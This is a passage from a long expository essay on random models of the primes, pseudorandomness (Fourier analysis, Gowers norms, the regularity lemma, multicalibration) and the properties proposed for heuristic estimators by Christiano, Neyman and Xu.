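Pintz's own objection concerns the count of all primes up to x, the quantity for which the model looked most successful. If each prime p is given weight ln p, the total up to x should be about x. In the random set, each n contributes ln n with probability 1/ln n and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has variance ln n − 1. The choices are independent, so the variances add, and the total has variance about x ln x. But if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the squared error for the actual primes is on average at most a constant times x, so the primes are more evenly spread than the random set. If the Riemann Hypothesis is false, the errors are sometimes much larger than the model allows, so the model is wrong in either case.

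The person who proved the bound for the actual primes, in 1920, was Cramér.

Soundararajan describes a similar discrepancy for intervals of length h near N. The model gives a variance proportional to ln N, but the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture gives a variance with ln(N/h) in place of ln N, which is half as large when h is √N. When h is a few times ln N, the two variances are nearly the same.

Pintz also showed that the usual repair cannot work. It rules out some composite numbers, such as the multiples of small primes, and then chooses independently among the remaining candidates, with higher probabilities to compensate. The variance is still too large unless the candidates are almost exactly the primes. So any model that gets the variance right without being given the primes must make its choices dependent on each other. The problem seems less serious for twin primes. Brent (2014), in *Twin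 primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, reports computations in which the corrected model fits twin primes better than the model fits primes.

### Biases in the remainders

Every prime except 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and in the long run the two remainders are equally common. In the nineteenth century Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that remainder 2 is usually slightly ahead. Among the first million primes, 499,829 leave remainder 1 and 500,170 leave remainder 2. A lead of 341 would not be unusual in a million coin tosses, where the typical difference is about 1,000, but it is unusual for the lead to switch so rarely from one remainder to the other. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak showed that, under some natural conjectures and in a suitable sense, remainder 2 is ahead among the primes up to x for 99.9% of all x.

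Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, found a much larger bias in the remainders of consecutive primes. If remainders on division by 3 were random, each of the four possible pairs would appear about 250,000 times among the first million primes. Instead, (1, 1) appears 215,873 times and (2, 2) appears 216,213 times, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) appear 283,957 times each. Last digits also repeat less often than they would at random. Among the first hundred million primes, a prime ending in 9 is followed by one ending in 1 about 8.0 million times, but by another ending in 9 only about 4.6 million times.

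Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan derive the bias from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. They reject the simpler explanation that after a prime ending in 9, numbers ending in 1, 3 and 7 get a chance to be prime before the next number ending in 9. Consecutive primes are rarely that close together, and the effect is too small to explain the bias. Their formula predicts that the bias disappears as x grows, but extremely slowly, at the rate of ln ln x/ln x. At the millionth prime, its leading terms give a shortfall of about 11% for repeated remainders, compared with 14% in the data. The bias therefore follows from corrections to the random model that mathematicians had accepted since the 1920s, but nobody had worked it out.

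### Two repaired models

In 1995 Granville changed Cramér's model to account for divisibility by small primes. Among the numbers between x and 2x, we first discard those divisible by any prime up to a limit slightly below ln x. We then include each remaining number independently, with the probability raised so that the overall density is still 1/ln n. The resulting random set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood formula and has the kind of irregularities in short intervals that Maier found.

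It also predicts longer gaps than Cramér did. As in Maier's argument, an interval of length about ln²x that starts at a multiple of all the discarded primes has fewer candidates than a typical one, by a factor of 1.12. Such an interval is more likely to contain no member of the set, so the longest gap should be at least about 1.12 ln²x, compared with Cramér's prediction of ln²x.

Banks and colleagues propose a model that picks one remainder at random for each prime p and deletes every number that leaves that remainder when divided by p. A number n survives if it is not deleted for any prime up to about n^0.56, Pólya's stopping point. The actual primes come from a similar process in which the deleted remainder is always 0 and the limit is √n. Numbers in the random model do not survive independently of one another, so it is not the kind of model that Pintz ruled out. With probability 1, it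 satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood formula with errors of about √x for patterns that are not too large, whereas Granville's set has much larger errors.

The longest gap in this model depends on how few numbers can survive in an interval when the deleted remainders are chosen to remove as many as possible. This minimum is not known. Banks and colleagues prove that the gap is at least about 1.12 ln²x and at most about 0.56 ln²x × (ln ln x/ln ln ln x), and they find the same bounds for Granville's model. If a widely held conjecture about the minimum is true, the longest gap is about 1.12 ln²x in both models.

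The record ratio of 0.92 is below both Cramér's prediction and the newer one. *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (2026), a paper on proving that large gaps exist, remarks that finite data cannot be used to decide between such predictions, because they concern the limit.

Mathematicians still use all three models. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) uses Granville and Allysa Lumley's version of the corrected Cramér model to predict how many primes a short interval can contain. *Products of two elements of Granville's random model in residue classes* (2026) studies a conjecture about which remainders the products of two primes can leave on division by q. The corresponding statement is true in Granville's and Cramér's models. In the model of Banks and colleagues, which is the most accurate of the three about gaps, it can fail when q is a multiple of 2 or 3. For instance, the random remainder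 for the prime 2 is 1 half the time, and then the set contains only even numbers, so no product is odd.

### Which corrections to allow

Granville warns that it seems possible to get incorrect conclusions from "more-or-less, any variant of Cramér's model". This is a serious problem for a heuristic estimator, which has to choose a model by a fixed rule. It need not be a problem for a mathematician looking for promising conjectures, who can consider whether small divisors matter to her question and choose a model accordingly. Christiano and colleagues note that people usually trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions and decide informally which questions those are, but Pintz's objection concerns a question that is clearly global.

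Christiano and colleagues point out in a footnote that if a heuristic argument may impose any proved property of the primes on the random set, it can lead to any conclusion. Our twin prime estimate depended on which properties we imposed. There are 205 twin prime pairs up to 10,000, and the uncorrected estimate was 160. Correcting for evenness alone would have made the estimate worse by doubling it to 320, while correcting for evenness, multiples of 3 and so on gave about 210.

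Conditioning Cramér's model on a true statement can make its predictions worse. The model gives a probability of about one in six million that there are no primes between 1,000 and 1,100, and about one in 10²³ that the members of the random set up to 100 are exactly the odd primes 3, 5, 7, ..., 97. The statement "either there are no primes between 1,000 and 1,100, or the odd primes up to 100 are 3, 5, 7, ..., 97" is true and easy to prove, because its second half is true. If we condition the model on this statement, at least one of the two unlikely events must happen, and the first is far more likely than the second. The model then gives a probability of more than 99.99% that there are no primes between 1,000 and 1,100, although 1,009 is prime.

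Here we can correct the mistake by checking 1,009, but we couldn't do that for a claim about numbers too large to test. We could also split the statement into its two halves and impose only the second, which would leave the original estimate unchanged. A person does this without thinking, because the first half was obviously included to distort the estimate. Under the rule, however, it counts as a proved property of the primes, like the fact that all of them except 2 are odd.

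## Structure, pseudorandomness and when independence can be proved

In the random models of the primes, a person had to decide which regularities to impose. For some questions, however, mathematicians can prove that once they have accounted for certain regularities, treating the rest as independent gives nearly the right answer. They split an object into a structured part and a *pseudorandom* part, which no test in a stated family can distinguish from a random one. They then show that the pseudorandom part hardly affects the quantity they want.

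In *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes*, Tao finds this idea in several very different proofs of Szemerédi's theorem. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that any dense set, meaning one with a positive proportion of the whole numbers, contains arbitrarily long *arithmetic progressions*, runs of evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23. A random set contains them because every progression has some chance of lying in it, and a periodic set contains them because it repeats. An arbitrary set could lie anywhere between these extremes. The proofs show, roughly, that every dense set includes a large pseudorandom subset of a structured set, and then combine the two reasons to find progressions in it.

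### Removing structure piece by piece

Tao's *Structure and randomness in combinatorics* (2007) gives a general way to separate structure from pseudorandomness. Let f be a function on a large finite set, with the average of f² at most 1. A chosen family of simple functions, also with average square at most 1, counts as structured. Then f is ε-pseudorandom if the average of f × v is between −ε and ε for every v in the family.

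If f is not ε-pseudorandom, some v in the family correlates with it. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of v from f lowers the average square by at least ε². This step is repeated on what is left until the remainder is ε-pseudorandom. The average square starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, so the process stops after at most 1/ε² subtractions. The pieces removed make up the structured part. With ε = 0.1, a hundred simple functions are enough, however large the set is.

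Whether a function is pseudorandom depends on which family of functions counts as structured. Tao gives the example of a function on strings of bits that is +1 if the number of pairs of ones in the string is even and −1 if it is odd. This function is highly pseudorandom if the family contains only parities of chosen bits, but it belongs to the family if parities of quadratic expressions in the bits are included. If every function counts as structured, no function has a pseudorandom part.

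This simple split is often too crude to use. If there are a hundred structured pieces, errors of up to 0.1 in each can add up to more than the quantity of interest. Tao's stronger version allows a small error as a third part, which lets us make the remainder as pseudorandom as we like relative to the number of structured pieces. However, that number can become enormous.

### Three evenly spaced numbers

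Let N be an odd prime and A a set of δN numbers modulo N. If x and r are chosen at random modulo N, what is the probability that x, x + r and x + 2r are all in A?

Each of the numbers x, x + r and x + 2r is in A with probability δ. Any two of these events are exactly independent, because every pair of positions is equally likely. The presumption of independence gives δ³ as the probability that all three are in A, but pairwise independence does not guarantee this. For example, if A is the block of numbers from 0 to N/10, then δ³ = 0.001. When x and x + 2r are both in the block, x + r is also in the block if their sum is even, which happens about half the time. The true probability is therefore about ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.

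Fourier coefficients measure how far a set is from behaving independently in this problem. Let f(x) be 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. For each k from 0 to N − 1, define

c(k) = the average over x of f(x) e^(−2πikx/N).

We can picture c(k) by winding the numbers from 0 to N − 1 evenly around a circle k times and putting a small weight at each member of A. The size of c(k) measures how much the weights concentrate on one side of the circle. When k = 0, every weight sits at the same point, so c(0) = δ.

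The coefficients determine f, since f(x) is the sum of c(k) e^(2πikx/N) over all k. Substituting this into f(x) f(x + r) f(x + 2r) gives a sum over three indices j, k and l, in which c(j) c(k) c(l) is multiplied by the average of

e^(2πi[x(j + k + l) + r(k + 2l)]/N).

The average over x and r is 1 if j + k + l and k + 2l are both multiples of N, and 0 otherwise. So only the terms with k = −2l and j = l remain, and the frequency of progressions is the sum of c(l)² c(−2l) over all l.

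The term with l = 0 is δ³. Let M be the size of the largest other coefficient. The remaining terms add up to at most M times the sum of |c(l)|² over l ≠ 0. By Parseval's identity, the sum over every l, including 0, is the average of f², which is δ. Without the l = 0 term it is δ − δ². Therefore

|frequency − δ³| ≤ M(δ − δ²).

We can now prove the independence estimate up to an error that we can calculate. The bound is useful when M is much smaller than δ². For a random set with δ = 0.1 and N about a million, M is typically about 0.001, so the error is at most about a tenth of δ³. For the block, M is about 0.098 and the bound is useless, as it must be, because the estimate is wrong by a factor of five.

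### Four evenly spaced numbers

A small M is not enough for progressions of length four. Let A contain the numbers x for which x² modulo N lies between 0 and δN. A classical calculation with sums of squares shows that every coefficient except c(0) is at most about ln N/√N. For N near a trillion this is less than 0.00003, so with δ = 0.1 the frequency of three-term progressions is within 1% of δ³. For four terms the presumption gives δ⁴, but the squares satisfy an identity:

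x² − 3(x + r)² + 3(x + 2r)² − (x + 3r)² = 0.

Three of the squares therefore determine the fourth. The first three behave independently, so all of them lie in the interval with probability about δ³. When they do, the fourth square equals x² − 3(x + r)² + 3(x + 2r)², which lies between −3δN and 4δN, and it falls between 0 and δN with probability 8/27 if δ is less than 1/4. All four squares therefore lie in the interval with frequency about 8δ³/27, which is about three times the presumed value when δ = 0.1 and thirty times when δ = 0.01. Any other short interval gives the same result, because the coefficients 1, −3, 3 and −1 add up to 0.

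Timothy Gowers introduced a series of stronger tests in his proof of Szemerédi's theorem. Let g = f − δ. The *U² norm* of g is the fourth root of the average of g(x) g(x + a) g(x + b) g(x + a + b), the product of g at the corners of a parallelogram. The U² norm adds nothing to the Fourier test, since this average equals the sum of the fourth powers of the sizes of g's Fourier coefficients. The *U³ norm* uses a third displacement c and is the eighth root of the average product of g at the eight corners of a box. Each higher norm adds another displacement in the same way.

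The U³ norm is large for the set defined by squares because the values of x² at the eight corners, taken with alternating signs, always add up to 0. At the four corners of a parallelogram they add up to 2ab, which varies with a and b, so the U² norm stays small. For N above 3, the frequency of four-term progressions in any set differs from δ⁴ by at most four times the U³ norm of g. The proof replaces f by δ one position at a time, and each replacement changes the frequency by at most that norm.

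### The inverse theorem

A large norm shows that g has some structure, but not what the structure is. For U², the Fourier coefficients identify it. If |g| is at most 1 everywhere and g has U² norm η, then some Fourier coefficient has size at least η². The *inverse theorem* for the higher norms is much harder. Green, Tao and Tamar Ziegler proved, for the numbers modulo N, that a bounded function with a large Uˢ⁺¹ norm must correlate with a *nilsequence* of degree s, a kind of generalised wave. The nilsequences of degree 2 include waves such as e^(2πiαn²), but also some that depend on less familiar expressions, such as √3 n times the whole part of √2 n.

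Applications depend on how strong the guaranteed correlation is. Leng, Sah and Sawhney (2024), in *Quasipolynomial bounds on the inverse theorem for the Gowers Uˢ⁺¹[N]-norm*, proved that if the norm is η, the correlation is at least exp(−(ln 1/η)^C), where C depends only on s. This quasi-polynomial bound is close to a polynomial one, which would be η^C = exp(−C ln 1/η). They used their bound to improve Gowers's upper bound on the density of a set with no k-term arithmetic progression, which had been the best known for general k.

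Gowers, Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved polynomial bounds for U³ in vector spaces over finite fields, where mathematicians often try out such arguments first. Peluse (2026) gives a shorter proof of a quantitative theorem for U⁴ in *Another proof of the U⁴(Fₚⁿ)-inverse theorem*, and remarks that the existing proofs for U⁴ and above are all long and involved.

### Graphs

The same split applies to graphs. Suppose a graph has edges between half of all pairs of its vertices. If the edges were independent, three random vertices would form a triangle with probability 1/8. But if the vertices are divided into two equal groups and the edges join exactly the pairs from different groups, the graph has no triangles, because two of any three vertices are in the same group.

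By Szemerédi's regularity lemma, every large graph can be divided into parts that account for nearly all such structure. For any tolerance ε, we can divide the vertices into equal parts, plus a small leftover set, so that nearly every pair of parts is *ε-regular*. This means that the edge density, the proportion of possible edges that are present, is almost the same between any sizeable subsets of the two parts as between the whole parts. If three parts are pairwise ε-regular with edge densities p, q and s, and ε is small compared with these densities, then three random vertices, one from each part, form a triangle with probability close to pqs.

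This is a proved case of Tao's advanced heuristic. The edges are correlated through the parts, so once we know the parts we can multiply their probabilities. In *Szemerédi's regularity lemma revisited*, Tao restates the lemma in these terms, as a theorem about events and random variables and not only about graphs.

The proof removes structure step by step, as before. Each simple function now equals 1 when one vertex is in a set S and the other is in a set T, and 0 otherwise. The number of parts depends on ε and not on the size of the graph, but it can be as large as a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) that gets taller as ε shrinks. A tower of five 2s is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Tao notes that numbers this large seem to be unavoidable in many cases.

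### A dense stand-in for the primes

Green and Tao used Szemerédi's theorem to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, even though the theorem doesn't apply to the primes directly because their density falls to zero.

They began with a larger set, the *almost primes*, roughly the numbers with no small prime factors. The primes make up a positive proportion of a suitably chosen set of almost primes, and the almost primes are provably pseudorandom in the sense the argument needs. They gave each almost prime a weight so that the weights average 1 over all numbers up to N. The weights are zero at most numbers and very large at a few, and the primes have a fixed share of the total.

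The next step is to replace the weighted primes with a *dense model*. We divide the numbers up to N into cells on which the relevant structured functions are nearly constant, and spread the weight of the primes in each cell evenly across it. The almost primes have average weight close to 1 in nearly every cell, so the primes average between 0 and about 1 there. The model is a dense function with the same overall average as the weighted primes, so Szemerédi's theorem implies that it has a positive frequency of progressions. The difference between the weighted primes and the model is pseudorandom, so it hardly changes that frequency, and the primes also contain progressions.

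The argument requires only the almost primes to behave randomly, and it does not show that the primes themselves are pseudorandom. It works equally well for any subset containing a positive proportion of the primes, even one chosen to be as irregular as possible. The dense model could have any structure, since Szemerédi's theorem covers every dense set.

Zhao (2013), in *An arithmetic transference proof of a relative Szemerédi theorem*, describes simplifications of the proof. Zhao, David Conlon and Jacob Fox weakened the pseudorandomness conditions. Gowers simplified the dense model step, as did Omer Reingold, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, who came to it from computer science.

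### Scores that should behave like coin tosses

The next conjectures are that particular sequences behave as if they were random, and most cases are unproved. The first concerns the scores from the earlier sampling example, +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 for an odd number. In 1965 Sarvadaman Chowla conjectured that the scores of nearby numbers are uncorrelated. For example, the product of the scores of n, n + 1 and n + 5, averaged over all n up to N, should tend to 0 as N grows, as it would for coin tosses. The same should hold for any k different shifts in place of 0, 1 and 5.

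With a single shift, the Chowla conjecture is equivalent to the prime number theorem. Lichtman (2026), in *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture*, calls the general statement a counterpart of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture for prime patterns. The Chowla conjecture is simpler in that the prediction is 0 for every pattern, with no corrections for small primes.

OpenAI recently proved the case of two shifts, building on a weaker version by Cédric Pilatte in which each n has weight 1/n. The cases of three or more shifts remain open. Tao and Joni Teräväinen have proved the weighted version for every odd number of shifts, but it remains open for even numbers from four up.

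The proved bound shrinks extremely slowly. OpenAI's bound on the average for two shifts is a constant divided by (ln N)^c, and Lichtman estimates that the method would give a c of only about 0.00001. To halve such a bound, ln N would have to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Lichtman proves a bound with any exponent below 1, but that proof uses some of the same methods as OpenAI's, so it is only a partial check on OpenAI's proof. Even with an exponent of 1, and ignoring the constant, the bound at N = 10²³ would be about 2%, while coin tosses would give an average of roughly 3 in a trillion.

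Wang and Yi (2026), in *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture*, extend OpenAI's method from the scores to the number of prime factors itself. They prove that the counts for n and n + 1 become independent as N grows. One of the two numbers is always even, which still links the counts, but this typically changes them by only a small amount, while their spread grows like √(ln ln N). The spread grows so slowly that it is still only about 2 at N = 10²³.

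In 2012 Peter Sarnak conjectured that the Möbius function is uncorrelated with a much larger family of test sequences, all those produced by deterministic processes with zero *entropy*. The Möbius function equals the score except that it is 0 for multiples of a square such as 4 or 9. Zero entropy roughly means that the number of distinguishable histories grows more slowly than exponentially with their length. The family includes periodic sequences and the waves e^(2πiαn²).

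Chowla's conjecture implies Sarnak's, as *Operator ergodic theorems with Möbius "weights"* (2026) points out. Mathematicians are still proving Sarnak's conjecture for one class of dynamical systems at a time. *Quantitative Rigidity of pseudo-rotations on the two-torus and Sarnak's conjecture* (2026) proves it for a class of maps on the surface of a torus.

### When the tests are programs

The step-by-step argument also works for simple functions other than waves and sets of vertices. In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a version in which the simple functions can be any family of tests, including all programs of a given size. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) restates the result. For any function g with values between 0 and 1, however hard it is to compute, there is a function h, not much more complex than the tests, such that the average of (g − h) ×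 t is at most ε in absolute value for every test t in the family.

The construction starts with h equal to the constant ½. If some test t, with values between −1 and 1, has an average product with g − h larger than ε, the next step adds εt to h and cuts off any values below 0 or above 1. If the average product is below −ε, the step subtracts εt instead. Each step lowers the average of (g − h)² by at least ε². This average starts at ¼ or less, so with ε = 0.1 there are at most 25 steps.

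Researchers studying fairness in prediction later arrived at the same condition and named it *multiaccuracy*. If h predicts who will default on a loan and each test picks out a group of borrowers, multiaccuracy requires the average prediction for each group to match that group's default rate. Multiaccuracy is closely related to the accuracy that researchers ask of heuristic estimators.

*Multicalibration* requires the match to hold separately for each value of the prediction. If a group contains 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 20% and 100 with a predicted risk of 80%, h predicts 100 defaults in total. If 30 of the first 100 and 70 of the second default, the total is right, so h can be multiaccurate, but it is not multicalibrated. According to *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), this stronger condition requires only a moderately more complex h.

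*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) relates these conditions to regularity lemmas for graphs. When g records the edges of a graph and the tests pick out pairs of vertex sets, a strict form of multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi's regularity lemma. Multiaccuracy corresponds to a weaker lemma by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan, which partitions the vertices into far fewer parts.

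### What an estimator could use

A heuristic estimator needs a criterion for when it has accounted for enough structure. These theorems provide one, under which no relevant structure is left when the remainder has a correlation of at most ε with every test in a family. For progressions, they also identify the relevant family and bound the error in the estimate, as in M(δ − δ²). There is no comparable theory of which tests matter for an arbitrary program, and the set defined by squares is an example where a natural choice of tests is too weak.

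Even with the right family, someone has to find the structure. The step-by-step argument applies if some v correlates with f, but it gives no quick way to find v. When N is a million, a laptop can calculate all the Fourier coefficients in well under a second. For SHA-256 there would be 2²⁵⁶ coefficients, each an average over 2²⁵⁶ inputs. The correlations between g − h and the tests are also averages that may take too long to compute, which is the kind of problem an estimator is supposed to solve. Sampling a million inputs would give each correlation to within about 0.001, which may be enough for a predictor of loan defaults, but not for very rare events.

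Each theorem requires a correlation to be small, so it gives no answer when nobody can test whether that is true. The presumption of independence gives an answer by setting every unchecked correlation to 0. Mathematicians expected the scores of n and n + 1 to be uncorrelated for decades before anyone could prove it, and they now expect the same for three or more shifts.

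## Heuristic estimators and the properties asked of them

A heuristic estimator takes an expression Y and a set of arguments Π and always returns a number, G(Y | Π), even where no theorem about structure and randomness applies. This is its main difference from a *proof checker*, a program that takes a mathematical statement and a candidate proof. The checker returns "true" if the candidate proves the statement, "false" if it disproves it, and no verdict otherwise. If Y is 1 when some statement holds and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate serves as a probability for that statement.

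Both programs have to be fast, and neither has to find the arguments, so the supplied arguments limit how good an estimate can be.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 4.5 for each and 90 for the sum. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, which shows that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876², changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs the estimate is 78, the true value of Y.

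A heuristic estimator takes a set Π of arguments because a single heuristic argument doesn't settle the question the way a valid proof does. If Alice notices a reason for Y to be large and Bob notices a reason for it to be small, a sensible estimate has to take both into account.

### Six properties

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have.

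The simplest property is that the estimator gets constants right, meaning that if Y is just a number c, then G(c | Π) = c for every Π. This covers only numbers that are already written out, so it does not by itself force the estimate of 2 × 2 to be 4, as Christiano and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. The property could hardly go much further, because "the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰" is also a fixed number, and an estimator that had to get every fixed number right would have to calculate all of them.

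*Linearity* means that G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π) for any constants a and b. We used it to get 90 as twenty times 4.5. Adding estimates requires no assumption about how the parts are related. Two fair coins give one head on average even if we glue them together, although gluing them changes the chance of two heads. Linearity can therefore be a strict rule, unlike the rule for products, which can only be a default.

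*Respect for proofs* means that anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π. Together with linearity and correct constants, this property also forces the estimate of a quantity to match its exact value once that value has been proved. For example, if d is the sixth decimal digit of √101, proofs that d − 5 ≥ 0 and 5 − d ≥ 0 together force the estimate of d to be 5. Similarly, if someone proves that two expressions are equal, their estimates must agree. How much the property demands depends on the proof system, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an estimator that respects as many kinds of proof as possible.

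The estimate should not depend on the order of the arguments or on whether any are repeated. Supplying the proof about √101 twice, for example, should leave the estimate at 90.5. Otherwise people could change the estimate by repeating an argument or presenting their argument last.

The estimator should also ignore irrelevant arguments. A proof about the sixth digit of √200 should not change the estimate of our sum, which stops at √120.

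Finally, the estimator should presume independence. If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) should equal G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

Four of these properties are exact, so we can prove or disprove that a given program has them. Indifference to irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think that X and Y are related". Relevance can depend on the other arguments in Π. For example, a proof that Z = 1 is irrelevant to X until another argument shows that X = Z.

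In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they did not claim that these properties would be enough to make an estimator reasonable. The 2024 paper still describes a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm.

### The midpoint of the proved bounds

The exact properties already exclude some estimators that look sensible. For example, suppose that every argument is a proof that X lies between two numbers, and that the estimator returns the midpoint between the highest proved lower bound and the lowest proved upper bound. This estimator respects proofs, since a proved lower bound of 0 keeps the midpoint at 0 or above, and the order of the proofs doesn't affect its estimate.

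Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint estimate is ½ for each. Nobody can prove more about the product AB than that it is 0 or 1, so its midpoint estimate is also ½. If we presume independence, the estimate for AB should be ¼.

The same reasoning gives ½ for A(1 − B), for (1 − A)B and for (1 − A)(1 − B). These four products cover every combination of A and B, so exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0. Their sum is provably 1, but the four estimates add up to 2, which breaks linearity. Someone who bet on all four products by buying a ticket on each for ½ would pay 2 and always get back 1.

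### Circuits

Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose Boolean circuits as a simple setting in which to look for a better heuristic estimator. A Boolean circuit computes one bit from several input bits using gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. This extends a familiar problem in logic, deciding whether a formula is true for every setting of its variables. Such formulas contain no phrases like "for every whole number", and logicians understood them before they understood the logic of general statements. Christiano, Neyman and Xu hope that understanding circuits can similarly be a step toward understanding heuristic arguments in general.

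The obvious method is to treat the two inputs of every gate as independent. The following circuit, adapted from *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, has three input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃.

| Gate | Calculation | Estimated probability of 1 | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Q | z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| R | z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| S | P AND Q | 3/8 | 3/8 |
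| T | P AND R | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | S XOR T | 30/64 | 2/8 |

Every estimate except the last is exact. The output is 1 when exactly one of S and T is 1. If S and T were independent, this would have probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or 47%. But S and T both take P as an input, so they tend to be 1 together. They are both 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, or 25% of the time, while independence gives 9/64, or 14%. The output is therefore 1 less often than the method predicts, only for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), or 25% of the time.

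Given an argument about the shared gate, we can use Tao's advanced heuristic. P is 1 half the time, and when it is 0, so are S, T and the output. When P is 1, S equals Q and T equals R, and each is 1 with probability 3/4. If we presume that S and T are independent when P is 1, exactly one of them is 1 with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. The new estimate for the output is half of this, 12/64, which is too low, but the error has fallen from 14/64 to 4/64.

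A further argument removes the remaining error. When P is 1, one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so Q and R cannot both be 0. They are therefore both 1 with probability 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2, and otherwise exactly one is 1. This gives the output's true value of 1/4.

We could have tried every input in a circuit with only eight, but this is impossible in a large circuit. There, an estimator would need to make this kind of revision whenever someone supplied the argument for it. If one argument shows that the output is 1 only when ten apparently unrelated, unbiased bits are all 1, the estimate should be about 1/1,024. If a second argument then shows that two of those bits almost always agree, the estimate should rise to about 1/512.

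Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, constructed an estimator for circuits that is efficient and linear and respects proofs. Its arguments are proofs of linear inequalities between the output probabilities of various circuits. The estimator finds a set of probabilities that satisfies all the inequalities, then fits a linear model to these probabilities to estimate the output probability of the circuit in question. Usually many sets of probabilities satisfy the inequalities, and the estimator picks one arbitrarily.

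Neyman shows that trying to improve the estimator by averaging over all the possible sets makes it sensitive to irrelevant arguments. Suppose we know nothing about three circuits with output probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The average estimate for each is ½. A fourth circuit outputs 1 when all three of them do, with probability p. Whatever the three circuits are, p is at most the smallest of p₁, p₂ and p₃, and at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. These bounds give no information about the first circuit, but supplying them raises its estimate from ½ to 14/25.

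This happens because larger values of p₁, p₂ and p₃ leave more room for p. If all three are 0.2, p can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, but if all three are 0.6, the range is 0 to 0.6. An average over every combination therefore gives more weight to the high values. Neyman also proved that no efficient estimator for circuits can have the exact properties of linearity and respect for proofs and also always return a number between 0 and 1, unless the complexity classes P and PP are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt.

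### Accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones

Even an estimator with all six properties might be useless if it did not accept the arguments that people find convincing. Christiano, Neyman and Xu therefore propose a separate test, which starts from an informal argument that some quantity X is about μ, such as that the number of twin primes up to N is about 1.32 N/ln²N. An estimator G accepts the argument if someone can write a formal version π for which G(X | π) = μ.

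The estimator should also resist spurious arguments, but nobody has defined a spurious argument. The proposed solution is to use only cases in which a significant revision to a heuristic estimate μ of X would astonish experts. In these cases, the heuristic argument for μ should have a formal version π such that G(X | Π) is close to μ for every set Π that contains π, even if the other arguments in Π were chosen to mislead.

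An estimator could pass any fixed list of such cases by storing the answers. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest testing it on examples its designers have not seen, or requiring it to be simple. Examples are plentiful. From a sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. Besides the 30% that Cramér's model supports, about 6% follow from density calculations like the one for Fermat's equation, so many of the others need their own arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu treat these figures with caution because, without formal rules, nobody can measure how easily people could produce equally convincing arguments for false conclusions.

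The test also depends on the experts being right about which estimates are settled. Before Maier's theorem, for example, a test could reasonably have included Cramér's estimate for the number of primes in a short interval. That test would have failed an estimator that could follow Maier's argument and passed one that ignored it.

### Good arguments can make an estimate worse

Christiano, Neyman and Xu leave out the natural requirement that a valid argument never increase the error of an estimate, because even an ideal reasoner could not meet it.

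Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1. With no information, the estimate for each is 0, and so is the estimate for A + B + C. A proof that A = 1 then raises the estimate for the sum to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

The proof still improves the estimate on average. If B and C are as likely to be +1 as −1, the error shrinks from 3 to 2 or from 1 to 0 three times in four, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. The direction of an estimator's next revision should not be predictable, but in either example the revision can turn out to be in the wrong direction. The proof about √101 moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, when the true answer was 78. The proofs supplied may also be a biased selection. Someone who supplied only the proofs for the nine digits above 4.5 would push the estimate up to 109.5.

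### Deduction and induction

The definition of an estimator allows Monte Carlo sampling, since each argument could be a single evaluated case and the program could return the average. Christiano, Neyman and Xu are mainly interested in a narrower class, *deductive* estimators. A deductive estimator derives consequences from the definition of a quantity, while an *inductive* estimator extrapolates from some observed consequences to the rest. The earlier example of the scores of numbers up to 2³⁰ showed this difference, which can be stated exactly for a sum.

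Let S be the sum of f(x) over N different values of x, and suppose that earlier arguments give an estimate of m for the average of f. We then calculate f at k particular values x₁, ..., xₖ. A deductive estimator corrects these terms and leaves all the others alone:

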